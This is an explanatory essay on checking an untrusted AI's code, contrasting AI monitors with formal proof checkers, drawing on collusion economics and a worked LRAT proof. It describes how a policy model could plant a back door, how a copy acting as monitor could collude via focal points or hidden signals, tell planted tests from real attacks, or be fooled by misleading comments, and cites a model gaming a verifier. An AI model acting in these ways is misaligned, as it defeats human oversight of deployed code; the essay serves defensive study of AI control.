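# AI monitors that can collude and proof checkers that cannot: two ways to check the work of an untrusted AI

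## Two ways to check the work of an untrusted AI

An untrusted model is an AI model that nobody has shown to have good intentions, so any arrangement for using it must work even if the model acts against its users. Developers now give such models much of the work of writing software, and they need a way to decide which results to accept. They can ask a second AI model to review the work, or they can use a small, fixed program that accepts the work only if it comes with a valid formal proof. A server's access-control function illustrates both methods.

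Such a function controls network access to whatever the server protects. It receives a request (an address on the server and an operation, such as reading or changing a setting), looks up the sender and the sender's rights, checks all of this against a table of rules, and returns yes or no. Suppose an AI writes the function, the code compiles and passes its tests, and nobody has time to read it.

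That last condition is now common. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. The developers reported that AI-assisted writing adds to reviewers' workload, which can lead to shallow or skipped reviews, and those who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, the agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases. Users typically discovered errors only by inspecting the output.

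Flaws in access-control code can be easy to miss. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) lists several in security gateways. In one, the management interface of a Palo Alto Networks firewall took an HTTP header, a line of text sent with a web request, as evidence that the sender had logged in, so an attacker could gain an administrator's access by setting that header. If the AI's function contained the same flaw, it would still run without crashing. Automated bug-finding tends to miss such flaws, according to *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), because a memory error makes the program crash, whereas one user reading another user's record is an error only under a rule that the code never states.

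### A second AI as monitor

Researchers call the AI model that does the task the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The *monitor* is the AI model that reads the policy's work and judges whether it is safe or correct. In the example, the monitor receives the function, perhaps with the instructions the policy worked from, and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The function goes onto the server if the score is low and to a person if it is high. This setup takes little work. Nobody has to state exactly what the function should do, because the monitor can use a plain English description and its general knowledge of how attackers break into servers.

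The score's usefulness depends on how well the monitor understands the code. Developers may have an older, weaker model that they trust, perhaps because it is too limited to plan anything elaborate. That model might catch an obvious header check, but it may well miss one that the policy has spread over three files, where one file copies headers into the session record, another tidies the record, and a third reads the sender's role from it. A monitor as capable as the policy has a better chance of catching it, but the only model that capable may be a second copy of the policy.

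*Untrusted monitoring* uses an untrusted model, often a copy of the policy, to monitor the policy's work. The monitor can follow the work, but developers have no more reason to trust it than to trust the policy, because whatever made them unsure of the policy's intentions applies equally to a copy with the same weights. Testing the copy beforehand helps only in part. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that empirical evaluation has difficulty ruling out a system that detects features of the test environment and uses them to subvert the test.

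### A proof checker in the monitor's place

With a proof checker, somebody first has to write a *specification*, a formal statement of what the function must do or never do. For the server it could be:

∀q ∀s: grant(q, s) ⇒ ∃r ∈ R: permits(r, q, s)

In words, for every request q and every session s, if the function grants q to s, then some rule r in the table R permits it. Iammongkol and colleagues define a rule as permitting a request if the request's address equals the rule's address, the rule lists the operation, the sender's role is at least the rule's minimum role, and the session holds every special right the rule requires. Under their sample rules, an administrator may send changes to an address that an operator may only read.

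None of these conditions mentions a header. If a sender who has not logged in sets the header, the flawed function grants the request even though no rule permits it, so the function does not meet the specification. A false statement has no valid proof in a consistent logic, so the policy, however capable, cannot prove that the function meets the specification unless it first removes the flaw.

Even a function that refuses every request satisfies the formula. Iammongkol and colleagues use an automatic solver to prove the stronger property that the enforcement code accepts a request if and only if the rules allow it.

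A *proof* here is a text in a formal language in which every step follows from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A *proof checker* is a program that decides whether a given proof establishes a given statement. People and AI systems usually write such proofs in a proof assistant, a large program such as Lean or Isabelle that also includes tools for finding proofs. Only the proof assistant's small core, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects a proof. Mistakes in the search tools do little harm, because the kernel checks their output. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 5,000 lines of C++ and describes its single operation as determining whether a given proof establishes a given statement. The paper applies Lean to patents, so it is a second-hand source on Lean itself.

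Engineers have proved statements of this kind about a system in real use. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the development, largely at Amazon Web Services, of a language for access rules and an engine that applies them. The team wrote a model of the engine in about 1,700 lines of Lean and proved that it allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Lean checks all the proofs and compiles the models in about three minutes. The production code is a separate program of about 15,700 lines of Rust, which the team compares with the model on millions of random inputs. Cedar's users therefore rely on testing, not proof, for evidence that the production code matches the model.

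### Shared error, collusion and exploitation

Suppose the function with the header flaw passes its check and goes onto the server. Outside observers see only a low suspicion score or an accepted proof. It matters why the check missed the flaw, because the remedy depends on the cause.

In a *shared error*, the policy and the monitor make the same mistake without either trying to deceive. The policy wrote the header check on the assumption that only the company's own equipment could set the header. Because the monitor learned from the same texts about the same sort of servers, it makes the same assumption and returns a score of 0.05.

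Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. With n = 100, a second check would cut the maximum failure rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000. It is doubtful that two copies of the same model fail independently. If the monitor misses exactly the flaws that the policy tends to write, the rate stays at one in 100.

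Misread requirements can have the same effect. Vatsa and colleagues discuss the rule that band members may download the tracks of their album. If the code simply gives users a "band member" role, a member of any band can download the album. A reviewing model that interprets the rule the same way will miss the error. Their system lets an AI model stand in for the human reviewer, and it can also have a model from a different family audit the final rules, which is a sensible precaution if models of one family tend to make the same mistakes.

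*Collusion* is when a monitor knowingly passes bad work because it shares or serves the policy's aim. Here the policy adds the header check on purpose so that it can get into the server later, and the monitor recognises the back door but still returns 0.05. The two models need not have communicated, since a copy may have the same aim from the start, but the monitor does have to recognise the code as something to let through. Using a more capable monitor is the natural way to fix an oversight, but it would not fix collusion and could make it easier, because a more capable model is also better at recognising a back door that its copy has left.

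*Exploitation* is getting bad work accepted through a flaw in the checker, without the checker colluding. Both monitors and proof checkers are vulnerable to it. The policy might add a comment to the code claiming that the security team has approved the header, which might lower the monitor's score. If a proof checker's kernel has a bug, a policy may find an invalid proof that the kernel accepts.

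*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and it counts the exploitation of checker bugs among the threats the system must withstand. The paper does not assume targeted malice, since an agent rewarded for each passing verdict already has a reason to look for an easy way to pass. It cites one model that learned to insert a command telling the verifier to assume a falsehood, from which any statement can be proved. Engineers can fix such a flaw once they find it, and the checker cannot collude with the agents to get around the fix.

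When the checker is an AI, these failures are hard to tell apart afterwards because the monitor gives the same score, 0.05, in each case. Asking the monitor to explain the score helps little, since a monitor that colluded has every reason to claim it made an honest mistake.

A proof checker makes no assumptions about headers, so it cannot share the policy's mistaken one. But the specification can still contain that mistake. If whoever writes the specification counts the header as a valid sign of a login, the flawed function satisfies it, and the kernel correctly accepts a valid proof.

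### Where the proof-checking proposal comes from

In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes this idea the centre of a plan for controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Under the plan, AI may discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proof. Humans write the checker and keep control of the specification, which AI helps them make complete.

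The plan relies on proofs being much faster to check than to find. Finding a valid proof can be very hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a verifier for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People would therefore need to understand the specification and a few hundred lines of checker, but not the AI or its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, which is very close to the server example. That specification is short, but somebody still has to define "valid", as the four conditions above do for one small language of rules.

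They also argue that only proof is sufficient. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough malicious AI may find. Even if a proof that a system is safe exists, though, people may not find it in time, or it may be too long to use. In 2023, as they acknowledged, AI systems could not yet write such proofs routinely. Philipp's system indicates that this is now much less of an obstacle for software of moderate size.

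Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and twelve others. The paper describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

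For the server, the world model can be almost empty as long as the specification covers only the function's inputs and outputs. "No outsider ever reads the records," however, is a claim about outcomes, and proving it would need a model of a world in which people lose their passwords and hardware misbehaves. Iammongkol and colleagues leave stolen credentials out of their guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

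"Verifier" is a broader term here than "proof checker". Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and strong guarantees begin at level 8. An ordinary formal proof is level 9, which they consider sufficient because people need to understand only the simple program that checks it. They also rank specifications, from 0 to 7. Level 2 is a natural-language specification that a black-box AI interprets. An AI monitor with a plain-English description of the access rules comes close to level 2.

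Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that produced it is aligned. The same is not true of a suspicion score from a copy of the policy. If they are right, choosing between the two methods involves more than comparing cost and accuracy. The claim to test is that a monitor can collude with the AI it checks but a proof checker cannot.

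## What collusion requires, and how countermeasures act on it

Economists have long studied what it costs to keep auditors, foremen and inspectors honest when the people they monitor can offer them something in return for silence. The answer depends on the monitor's goals, and a copy of the policy may not have the goals that the economic models assume.

### The price of an honest report

Jean Tirole published the standard model of collusion in 1986. It has three parties: a *principal*, who owns the enterprise but cannot observe the work; an *agent*, who does the work; and a *supervisor*, who observes the agent and reports to the principal. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole's 1985 working paper, gives the example of a factory. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, but the owner sees only that the pieces have arrived. A production engineer examines a sample and tells the owner how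 many faulty pieces it contained.

If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, honest reports cost the owner little. A fixed salary gives the engineer no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. This arrangement fails when payments can be hidden, because the worker loses money for each fault the engineer reports and will share some of that money with an engineer who reports fewer. The two can always choose the report that earns them the most together and split the gain, so Tirole concludes that the engineer in this factory is useless to the owner.

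The engineer is still worth hiring if the owner later learns something about the true quality of the pieces, because the engineer's pay can then depend on it. For the server's access-control function, the later evidence would be a break-in, which may happen a year after the monitor passed the function and may never be discovered.

Some versions of the model let a bribe lose value on the way, since a favour is often worth less to the person who receives it than it costs the giver. In the course notes *Moral Hazard*, the agent gives up an amount T and the monitor receives kT, where k is at most 1. If the evidence would cost the agent L, the agent will pay up to L to suppress it. The monitor therefore stays honest only if the reward w for reporting the evidence satisfies

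w ≥ kL

Suppose the evidence would cost the agent 100 and 80% of any bribe reaches the monitor. The reward for reporting the evidence then has to be at least 80, because the agent would pay at most 100 to suppress it, and the monitor would receive 80 of that. If the reward were 75, the agent could pay 96, the monitor would receive 76.8, and both would do better than with an honest report. If an honest report recovers the 100 for the principal, the principal keeps 20 after paying a reward of 80. If the monitor received the full bribe, the reward would have to be 100, and the principal would keep nothing.

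The fraction k need not be constant. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive the cost of a side deal from the rest of the model, and this cost varies with the amount at stake and the accuracy of the supervision.

Harsher penalties do not solve the problem. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) points out that a manager who faces a larger punishment can offer the auditor a larger bribe, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. In the example, doubling the agent's loss to 200 doubles the necessary reward to 160.

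The calculation also assumes that the monitor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. An AI monitor's suspicion score doesn't meet this assumption, because the monitor can return any number. If overseers paid 80 for every high score, they would also pay for false alarms.

### Why copies may need no bribe

In Tirole's theory, the supervisor cares only about income, not about whether faulty pieces get through. A coalition therefore needs a hidden transfer, and a principal who could block all such transfers would prevent collusion.

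Suppose instead that the monitor is a copy that shares the policy's aim of getting into the server. The attack's success is worth as much to the monitor as to the policy, say 100 in the units used above. The policy doesn't have to pay the monitor, so no value is lost in a transfer, the overseers have no payment to look for, and neither model has to trust the other to keep a promise. A reward of 80 no longer works, because the monitor gives up 100 by reporting the back door. The overseers would have to offer something worth at least 100 to the monitor, without knowing what it values or how much would be enough.

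Human supervisors come close to this when they act out of loyalty. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their employees and that it was very hard to get information from them about their own shops.

Two copies with the same weights can still have conflicting aims. Training may have left the model aiming for a high score on whatever task it is given. The copy that writes the function then aims to get it accepted, while the copy that reviews it aims to get credit for finding flaws. Tirole's model applies again in this case, and a reward for catching attacks can keep the monitor honest. But if the copies aim for a particular state of the world, such as a server with a backdoor, they need no bribe to collude, because the aim is met whichever copy brings it about. Overseers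 who do not know which kind of aim a model has must allow for collusion without a bribe.

### Four conditions

A monitor can collude without a bribe and get away with it only if four conditions hold. An AI monitor can meet all four, but a proof checker meets none of them.

To collude, the monitor needs *discretion over the verdict*. If a fixed rule determined the score from the text of the function, the monitor could not skew it. Discretion includes choosing how carefully to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport a finding from an agreement, made in advance, to stop monitoring. In the paper's model, the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. A monitor that is a copy of the untrusted AI might read carelessly without being paid, which would leave no finding for anyone to uncover later.

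It also needs *a stake in the verdict*, which may be a bribe or an aim that it shares with the policy.

The two models need *a way to coordinate*. The monitor has to recognise the back door as something to let through. The policy has to expect that it will, since a policy that expects to be caught has reason not to try. (A reckless policy may try anyway, and then only the monitor's half of the condition matters.)

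Finally, if the overseers test the monitor with attacks of their own, a colluding monitor needs *a way to tell real cases from tests*, because it has to let the policy's attacks through and flag the overseers' attacks. Without such tests, it can let through every attack it sees.

Removing any one of these conditions would be enough to prevent collusion, but most countermeasures only weaken the condition they act on.

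### Limiting discretion

Tirole predicted that organisations would respond to the threat of coalitions by running on impersonal rules, which leave people in the middle of the hierarchy with less to decide. Overseers can similarly require an AI monitor to answer fixed questions, such as whether the function reads any header before it confirms the login, and to cite the lines that support each answer. An ordinary program can then check that those lines exist, which makes some lies harder to tell. But the more completely a simple program can check an answer, the less the overseers need an AI to provide it. The monitor is most useful on questions that call for judgement, and it still has discretion in how it answers those.

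Overseers can also recheck some of the monitor's verdicts. In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money but never collude. The best contract may involve sending in external auditors at random. Suppose people read 5% of the functions that the monitor passes, and notice 60% of the back doors in the functions they read. Each attack then has a 3% chance of discovery even if the monitor always colludes. Over 50 attacks, the chance of discovering at least one is 78%.

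That may be enough to deter a policy that needs many successes, but it offers much less protection if a single back door is enough to achieve the policy's goal. The model also assumes that external auditors are honest. For AI-written code, the candidates are expert readers, who are slow, and older trusted AI models, which may not understand the code.

### Changing what the monitor stands to gain

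*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) addresses the case where no honest auditor is available. In its model, two supervisors who are both open to bribery each submit a report. If the reports differ, the supervisor with evidence receives a reward and the other a punishment.

Suppose the agent has 100 to protect, so it can offer each supervisor at most 50. Let the reward and the punishment both be 60. The table lists supervisor A's gain first and supervisor B's second.

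| | B tells the truth | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| A tells the truth | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
| A lies | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

A does better by telling the truth whatever B does. If B is truthful, A gets 0 instead of −10, and if B lies, A gets 60 instead of 50. The same holds for B, so both report truthfully, although each would get 50 if they could rely on each other to lie.

Kofman and Lawarrée note that the supervisors must be kept from communicating and that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated. Sending the second supervisor only some of the time saves money, but then, under their assumptions, collusion survives if the principal always or never tells the supervisors who came first. To prevent it, the principal has to tell the second supervisor only sometimes and keep the agent from knowing when. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can collect a reward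 for exposing it, and so demands a larger bribe than the agent can profitably pay.

Two copies of the policy would be a poor choice for these roles. If each values the attack's success at 100, each gets 100 from lying together, even without a bribe, and only 60 from exposing the other. Copies that read the same function are also likely to reach the same verdict, so their reports would seldom differ and the punishment would seldom apply. The scheme is more likely to work with two models from different developers, provided they do not share an aim.

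Another approach is to keep the agent from knowing how large a bribe the monitor would accept. In the model in *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017), a monitor who files a false report loses the wage w if the principal finds out, which happens with probability q. The monitor therefore accepts any bribe above qw. Suppose a crime is worth 50 to the agent, prosecution costs the agent 100, and q is 0.1. If everyone knows the wage, it has to be 500 to deter the crime, so that the bribe uses up the whole gain of 50. Suppose instead that the principal pays half the monitors 500 and the other half almost nothing, and only the monitors know who gets what. A small bribe works on half of them, but the other half report the crime, which costs the agent 50 on average and cancels the gain. The average wage falls from 500 to about 250. Ortner and Chassang find savings of more than 50% under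 plausible assumptions. They also show that random wages can be counterproductive when monitors already differ in how reluctant they are to take a bribe and the agent cannot see those differences.

von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, randomise the agent's pay as well as the supervisor's. In their example, a manager gains 10 if the supervisor confirms the wrong site for a new branch. The company picks one of three pay schedules at random and tells only the supervisor which it is. With a bribe of 5, the manager gains 5 under one schedule and loses 17 under another. Under the remaining schedule a false report would raise the manager's pay by 22, but it would cost the supervisor 11, so the supervisor refuses. On average the manager loses 4. A bribe above 11 would win over the supervisor under every schedule, but it costs more than the 10 it brings in. The manager's problem resembles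 that of a used-car buyer who knows that the sellers most willing to sell have the worst cars. In theory this removes the cost of collusion entirely.

The proof assumes that the supervisor cares only about money. Overseers could hide from the policy what they have promised the monitor. This might stop the two models from striking a deal if each pursues its own score, but it makes no difference if both pursue the same outcome, because they then have nothing to negotiate.

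Paying for honesty also wastes money on monitors who would have been honest anyway. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so has to reward both for refusing bribes. If that costs more than the harm dishonest auditors do, the principal may do better to tolerate some collusion. This may make sense for tax returns, but it is harder to justify when a single back door can give an attacker access to a server.

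### Coordination without messages

The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Noon at the booth stands out, and each person can expect the other to notice that, even though other times and places would work just as well. Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*.

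A policy and its monitor face the same kind of problem. The policy has to find an attack that the monitor will let through, and the monitor has to recognise it as the policy's. People looking for a focal point have to guess what a stranger finds obvious, which varies with time, place and the people involved. A model can use its own response to predict its copy's. Two copies may therefore coordinate without earlier contact, leaving overseers no message to intercept.

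Copies may still fail to collude, because there may be many possible attacks, none of which stands out. The two models are also in different situations, because the policy has a specification and a task, while the monitor has instructions to look for attacks. Overseers can increase that difference by varying the monitor's instructions, giving it information that the policy lacks, or choosing the monitor at random from several models after the policy has finished. The policy then knows less about the monitor whose behavior it has to predict. If the policy gains 1 from a successful attack and loses 9 from getting caught, it will attack only if it is more than 90% sure that the monitor will pass the code. Uncertainty can therefore deter the policy even if the monitor would usually have colluded.

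### Paraphrasing the work

The policy might also put a signal in the work itself. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons called this situation the prisoners' problem in *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and will punish them for anything that looks like a code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. In the AI case, the overseers are the warden, and the policy's code and comments are the letters.

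Research on steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking material, distinguishes a passive warden, who only reads what is sent, from an active warden, who may also change it. Reading alone may not be enough because, on a standard assumption of cryptography, two parties who share a secret can hide messages so well that no efficient test distinguishes them from normal traffic. An active warden can damage a hidden message without finding it. Wartime postal censors deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches in parcels and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply was "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the original wording carried a hidden message.

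The reply suggests that the exact word mattered, and the censor had removed it. If the two had agreed that news of the father's death was itself the signal, the message would have arrived intact.

Overseers can reword code in much the same way before the monitor sees it. A formatting program can remove the comments, rename the variables and standardise the layout, and a trusted model can rewrite the explanations. This destroys any signal that depends on the policy's choice of words or names. It also helps against some forms of exploitation, because it removes comments such as a false claim that the security team approved the code.

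A faithful rewrite must leave the function's behaviour unchanged, however. If the original grants access to anyone who sends a certain header, the rewritten version does too, and the monitor must be able to see this to detect the back door. A colluding monitor may need no other signal. The paraphraser can remove that signal only by repairing the function, which means doing the monitor's job, or by hiding the flaw from honest monitors as well. If only an untrusted model is capable enough to do the rewriting, using it adds another possible colluder.

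### Jamming

Paraphrasing replaces some features of the work with standard ones. Jamming adds noise to them. Suppose the policy can signal by choosing between two equivalent forms, such as the order of two independent checks, and the overseers reverse its choice with probability q. Each choice is a binary signal, and information theory gives the most information that one such signal can carry on average, its *capacity*:

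C(q) = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

H(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, that the noise adds. With no noise, each choice can carry one bit. Reversing one choice in ten (q = 0.1) cuts the capacity nearly in half, to 0.53 bits. At q = 0.4 it is 0.03 bits. It reaches zero only at q = 0.5, where the order the monitor sees is independent of the policy's choice.

A small capacity per choice can still be enough for collusion, because large programs contain many choices. A thousand choices at q = 0.4 can carry up to about 29 bits in total, and a monitor needs only one bit to learn whether an attack is real. Partial jamming therefore works best on short outputs, which leave little room for repetition.

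Overseers can often raise q to 0.5 for a feature they know about. For example, they can toss a coin for the order of the two checks and ignore the order that the policy chose. For features they have not thought of, q stays at 0. They also cannot randomise what the function does, because the server needs it to do the right thing. Two copies that coordinate on a focal point do not need a channel, so jamming does not stop them.

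### Planted attacks

The number of warnings a monitor gives is a poor measure of its honesty. Ortner and Chassang show that changing monitors' incentives can reduce reports of crime while crime itself rises, because reports depend both on how much crime there is and on how willing monitors are to report it. Similarly, a month without high suspicion scores could mean that the policy attempted nothing or that the monitor passed everything.

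Overseers can get around this by testing the monitor on cases whose answers they already know. A *planted attack*, also called a honeypot, is a harmful example that the overseers make themselves for such a test. For example, they might put the header flaw into a sound function and see whether the score rises.

Suppose they do this 300 times and the monitor catches all 300. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of a perfect record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 4.9%, and any higher miss rate would make it smaller. The overseers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, n catches out of n give a bound of roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A single miss in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Overseers also need to include harmless functions, because a monitor that flags everything would also catch every planted attack.

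The bound holds for real attacks only if they look like the planted ones to the monitor. Suppose the monitor wants to collude, recognises a share d of real attacks as real and passes those. It treats everything else honestly and never mistakes a test for a real attack. It still catches 300 out of 300, but the bound on its miss rate for real attacks becomes

d + (1 − d) × 1%

| Share of real attacks recognised as real (d) | Bound on the miss rate |
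|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 5.95% |
| 0.2 | 20.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% |

More tests hardly lower the bound, which at d = 0.2 falls only from 20.8% to 20.1% with 3,000 catches out of 3,000. Overseers also can't estimate d from the test results, because the monitor behaves perfectly on every test whether d is 0 or 0.5. They have to estimate it in some other way, and experiments on AI judges give some idea of how well models recognise tests.

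This is why predictable tests fail. If the planted flaws all come from one list, or always arrive in a batch on the same day, the monitor can learn what a test looks like and treat everything else as real. The value of d then approaches 1 while the monitor's test record stays perfect.

Realistic planted attacks make it harder for a monitor to collude without being caught. If it mistakes 1% of these tests for real attacks and passes them, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without passing one. To avoid detection, it must pass only the attacks it can identify as real with near certainty. The harder the tests are to tell from real attacks, the fewer attacks meet that standard. Planted attacks can therefore limit collusion even when they don't expose it, as long as the monitor acts to avoid being caught.

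The most realistic planted attacks would come from the policy itself, acting on secret instructions from the overseers. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) studies a close parallel in economics and proposes a contract that holds the monitor accountable for monitoring. As von Negenborn and Pollrich describe it, the principal occasionally tells the agent in secret to shirk, and the monitor has to notice. They point out that the agent and the monitor can undermine this contract with a side deal to report false evidence. A policy that writes the tests knows which attacks are tests, and if it can tell the monitor, the tests lose their value. Overseers can avoid this by writing the attacks themselves, but their attacks may look less like the policy's own and will contain only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

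## Why a proof checker cannot collude

Planted attacks show overseers how a monitor treats inputs that resemble the tests, but a short mathematical argument can cover every possible input to a proof checker. One of the simplest checkers works on formulas whose variables are either true or false, and a two-variable formula is enough to illustrate the argument.

### A refutation in two steps

To check whether the access-control function ever grants a request that no rule permits, a tool can turn "the function grants this request and no rule permits it" into a formula, and a program called a solver can look for values that make it true. If the solver finds some, they describe a wrongly granted request, and anyone can confirm this by running the function. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no values work, there is nothing to inspect, as Philipp points out. The solver therefore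 has to supply a *certificate*, a record that a small program can use to confirm the answer, so that nobody has to trust the solver.

Real formulas of this kind can have thousands of variables. Philipp's example has two, x and y, and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A *clause* is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. The claim is that no choice of true or false for x and y satisfies all four clauses. Two variables have only four combinations to try, but each additional variable doubles the number, so 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

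The certificate adds new clauses to the list until it reaches the *empty clause*, which contains no conditions and so can never hold. Each step gives a new clause and a hint, which lists the earlier clauses that justify the new one in the order the checker should use them.

Step 5 adds the clause "x" with the hint 1, 2. The checker assumes the opposite, that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true. Clause 2 needs x to be true or y to be false, and neither is the case. The assumption contradicts the list, so the checker adds "x" as clause 5.

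Step 6 adds the empty clause with the hint 5, 3, 4. The empty clause has no conditions to deny, so the checker starts with no assumptions. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails. The list contradicts itself, so the checker accepts the claim.

The checker never had to search for anything. In DRAT, an older format, the steps carry no hints, so the checker has to find the relevant clauses itself. LRAT, the format with hints, leaves that work to the *prover*, the person or program that produces the proof. This keeps the checker small enough to verify formally. The specification of Philipp's LRAT checker is 26 lines long.

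### The same proof without the fourth clause

Deleting clause 4 makes the claim false, because the other three clauses all hold when x and y are both true. Step 5 still passes, since it uses only clauses 1 and 2. Step 6 fails because its hint refers to clause 4, which is no longer on the list.

The prover could instead give the hint 5, 3, 1, which makes x and y true, but clause 1 then holds, so there is no contradiction. The prover could also try to add "not x" first. The checker would then assume that x is true, clause 3 would make y true, and again every clause would hold. A longer proof would also fail, even one with a million steps.

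Let *a* be the assignment in which x and y are both true. It satisfies every clause on the list. Suppose the prover proposes a new clause C that *a* violates. The checker starts by assuming that every condition in C is false, which agrees with *a*. It then works through the clauses in the hint. In each clause before the last, the values so far must make every condition false except one, which they leave open. Since *a* agrees with those values and satisfies the clause, it must satisfy the open condition, so the next value the checker derives also agrees with *a*. The last clause must be one that the checker's values violate completely. But those values all agree with *a*, which satisfies every clause on the list, so this step fails.

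So the checker adds only clauses that *a* satisfies. No assignment satisfies the empty clause, so the checker can never add it, whatever the prover submits. This holds for any satisfiable formula. LRAT also allows a kind of step that may exclude a particular satisfying assignment, but such a step always leaves at least one if there was one before, so the checker still cannot add the empty clause.

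### Every input, from anyone

This property is called *soundness*. For a formula F and a supposed proof P, it can be written as

∀F ∀P: check(F, P) = accept ⇒ F is unsatisfiable

"For every P" covers every text that fits in a file, including typing errors, random noise, and a text that a superhuman system produced after searching for years for a way to mislead the checker. The argument about *a* does not depend on who wrote P or why.

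Kang and Kim (2026) prove a general version in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. They consider a loop in which an AI model proposes candidates and a fixed procedure checks them, for a limited number of attempts. If the loop returns yes, that answer is correct however the model arrived at the candidate. A better model finds more of the existing proofs within the limit, but it can't change which statements have proofs. Each check also ends within a number of steps that one can bound in advance.

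The loop's "no" is far less reliable than its "yes". Kang and Kim show that every such loop wrongly gives up on infinitely many provable statements if no procedure can decide which statements are provable, as in any consistent logic with enough arithmetic. Repeated failures look the same whether no proof exists or the model hasn't found one yet. A checker may also reject a sound idea because of its form. In the original example with four clauses, a strict checker rejects step 6 with the hint 3, 5, 4, because clause 3 doesn't determine the value of any variable until clause 5 has made x true.

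Philipp accepts this because a wrong rejection "costs coverage, never soundness". In the server example, a good function stays off the server until the policy submits a better proof or a person reads the code. The wrong rejection lets nothing bad through, but the delay can still do harm if the function repairs a security hole that attackers are already using.

Philipp notes that a checker could satisfy the soundness theorem and still reject valid proofs whenever a hidden trigger appears, or copy its input to an extra output channel. Whoever built a checker with such a trigger could influence which of several correct functions reached the server, but could not get an incorrect one accepted. To exclude such behaviour, reviewers would have to require more of the specification, such as a theorem that the checker accepts all valid proofs, or an argument about side channels.

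### The checker and the conditions for collusion

A monitor can collude only if it can choose its verdict. A proof checker has no such choice, because F and P together determine its verdict. Anyone can rerun the check on another machine, and if the verdicts differ, at least one run went wrong.

An AI model with fixed weights and no randomness in its output is a fixed function too, and anyone with the weights can run it again. A second run would reveal whether somebody had altered the score, but not whether the score was right. If the weights lead the monitor to pass back doors that its copy has written, the second run also returns 0.05. The important difference between the checker and the monitor is how much people know about each function. The soundness theorem connects the checker's "accept" to the truth of the claim, while nobody has a theorem that connects a low suspicion score to the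 absence of a back door.

The checker also has no stake in the verdict. It compares clauses and keeps track of values, and none of its steps depends on what later happens to the server. A bribe couldn't change the verdict, so the overseers don't have to offer the checker a larger reward.

The two methods differ most in coordination. To collude with its monitor, a policy has to predict what the monitor will pass. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, even if the prover has the checker's complete source code and can predict every verdict. Overseers can therefore publish the checker's source code.

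Finally, a colluding monitor has to tell real attacks from tests. The checker gives the same text the same verdict in a test and in real use. Overseers may still want to test it with false proofs to find programming mistakes, but they do not need such tests to learn whether it is biased.

### Two ways to keep the trusted part small

Statements about real programs need a richer logic than clauses in x and y, and people prove them with proof assistants. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two designs that don't require users to trust the whole proof assistant.

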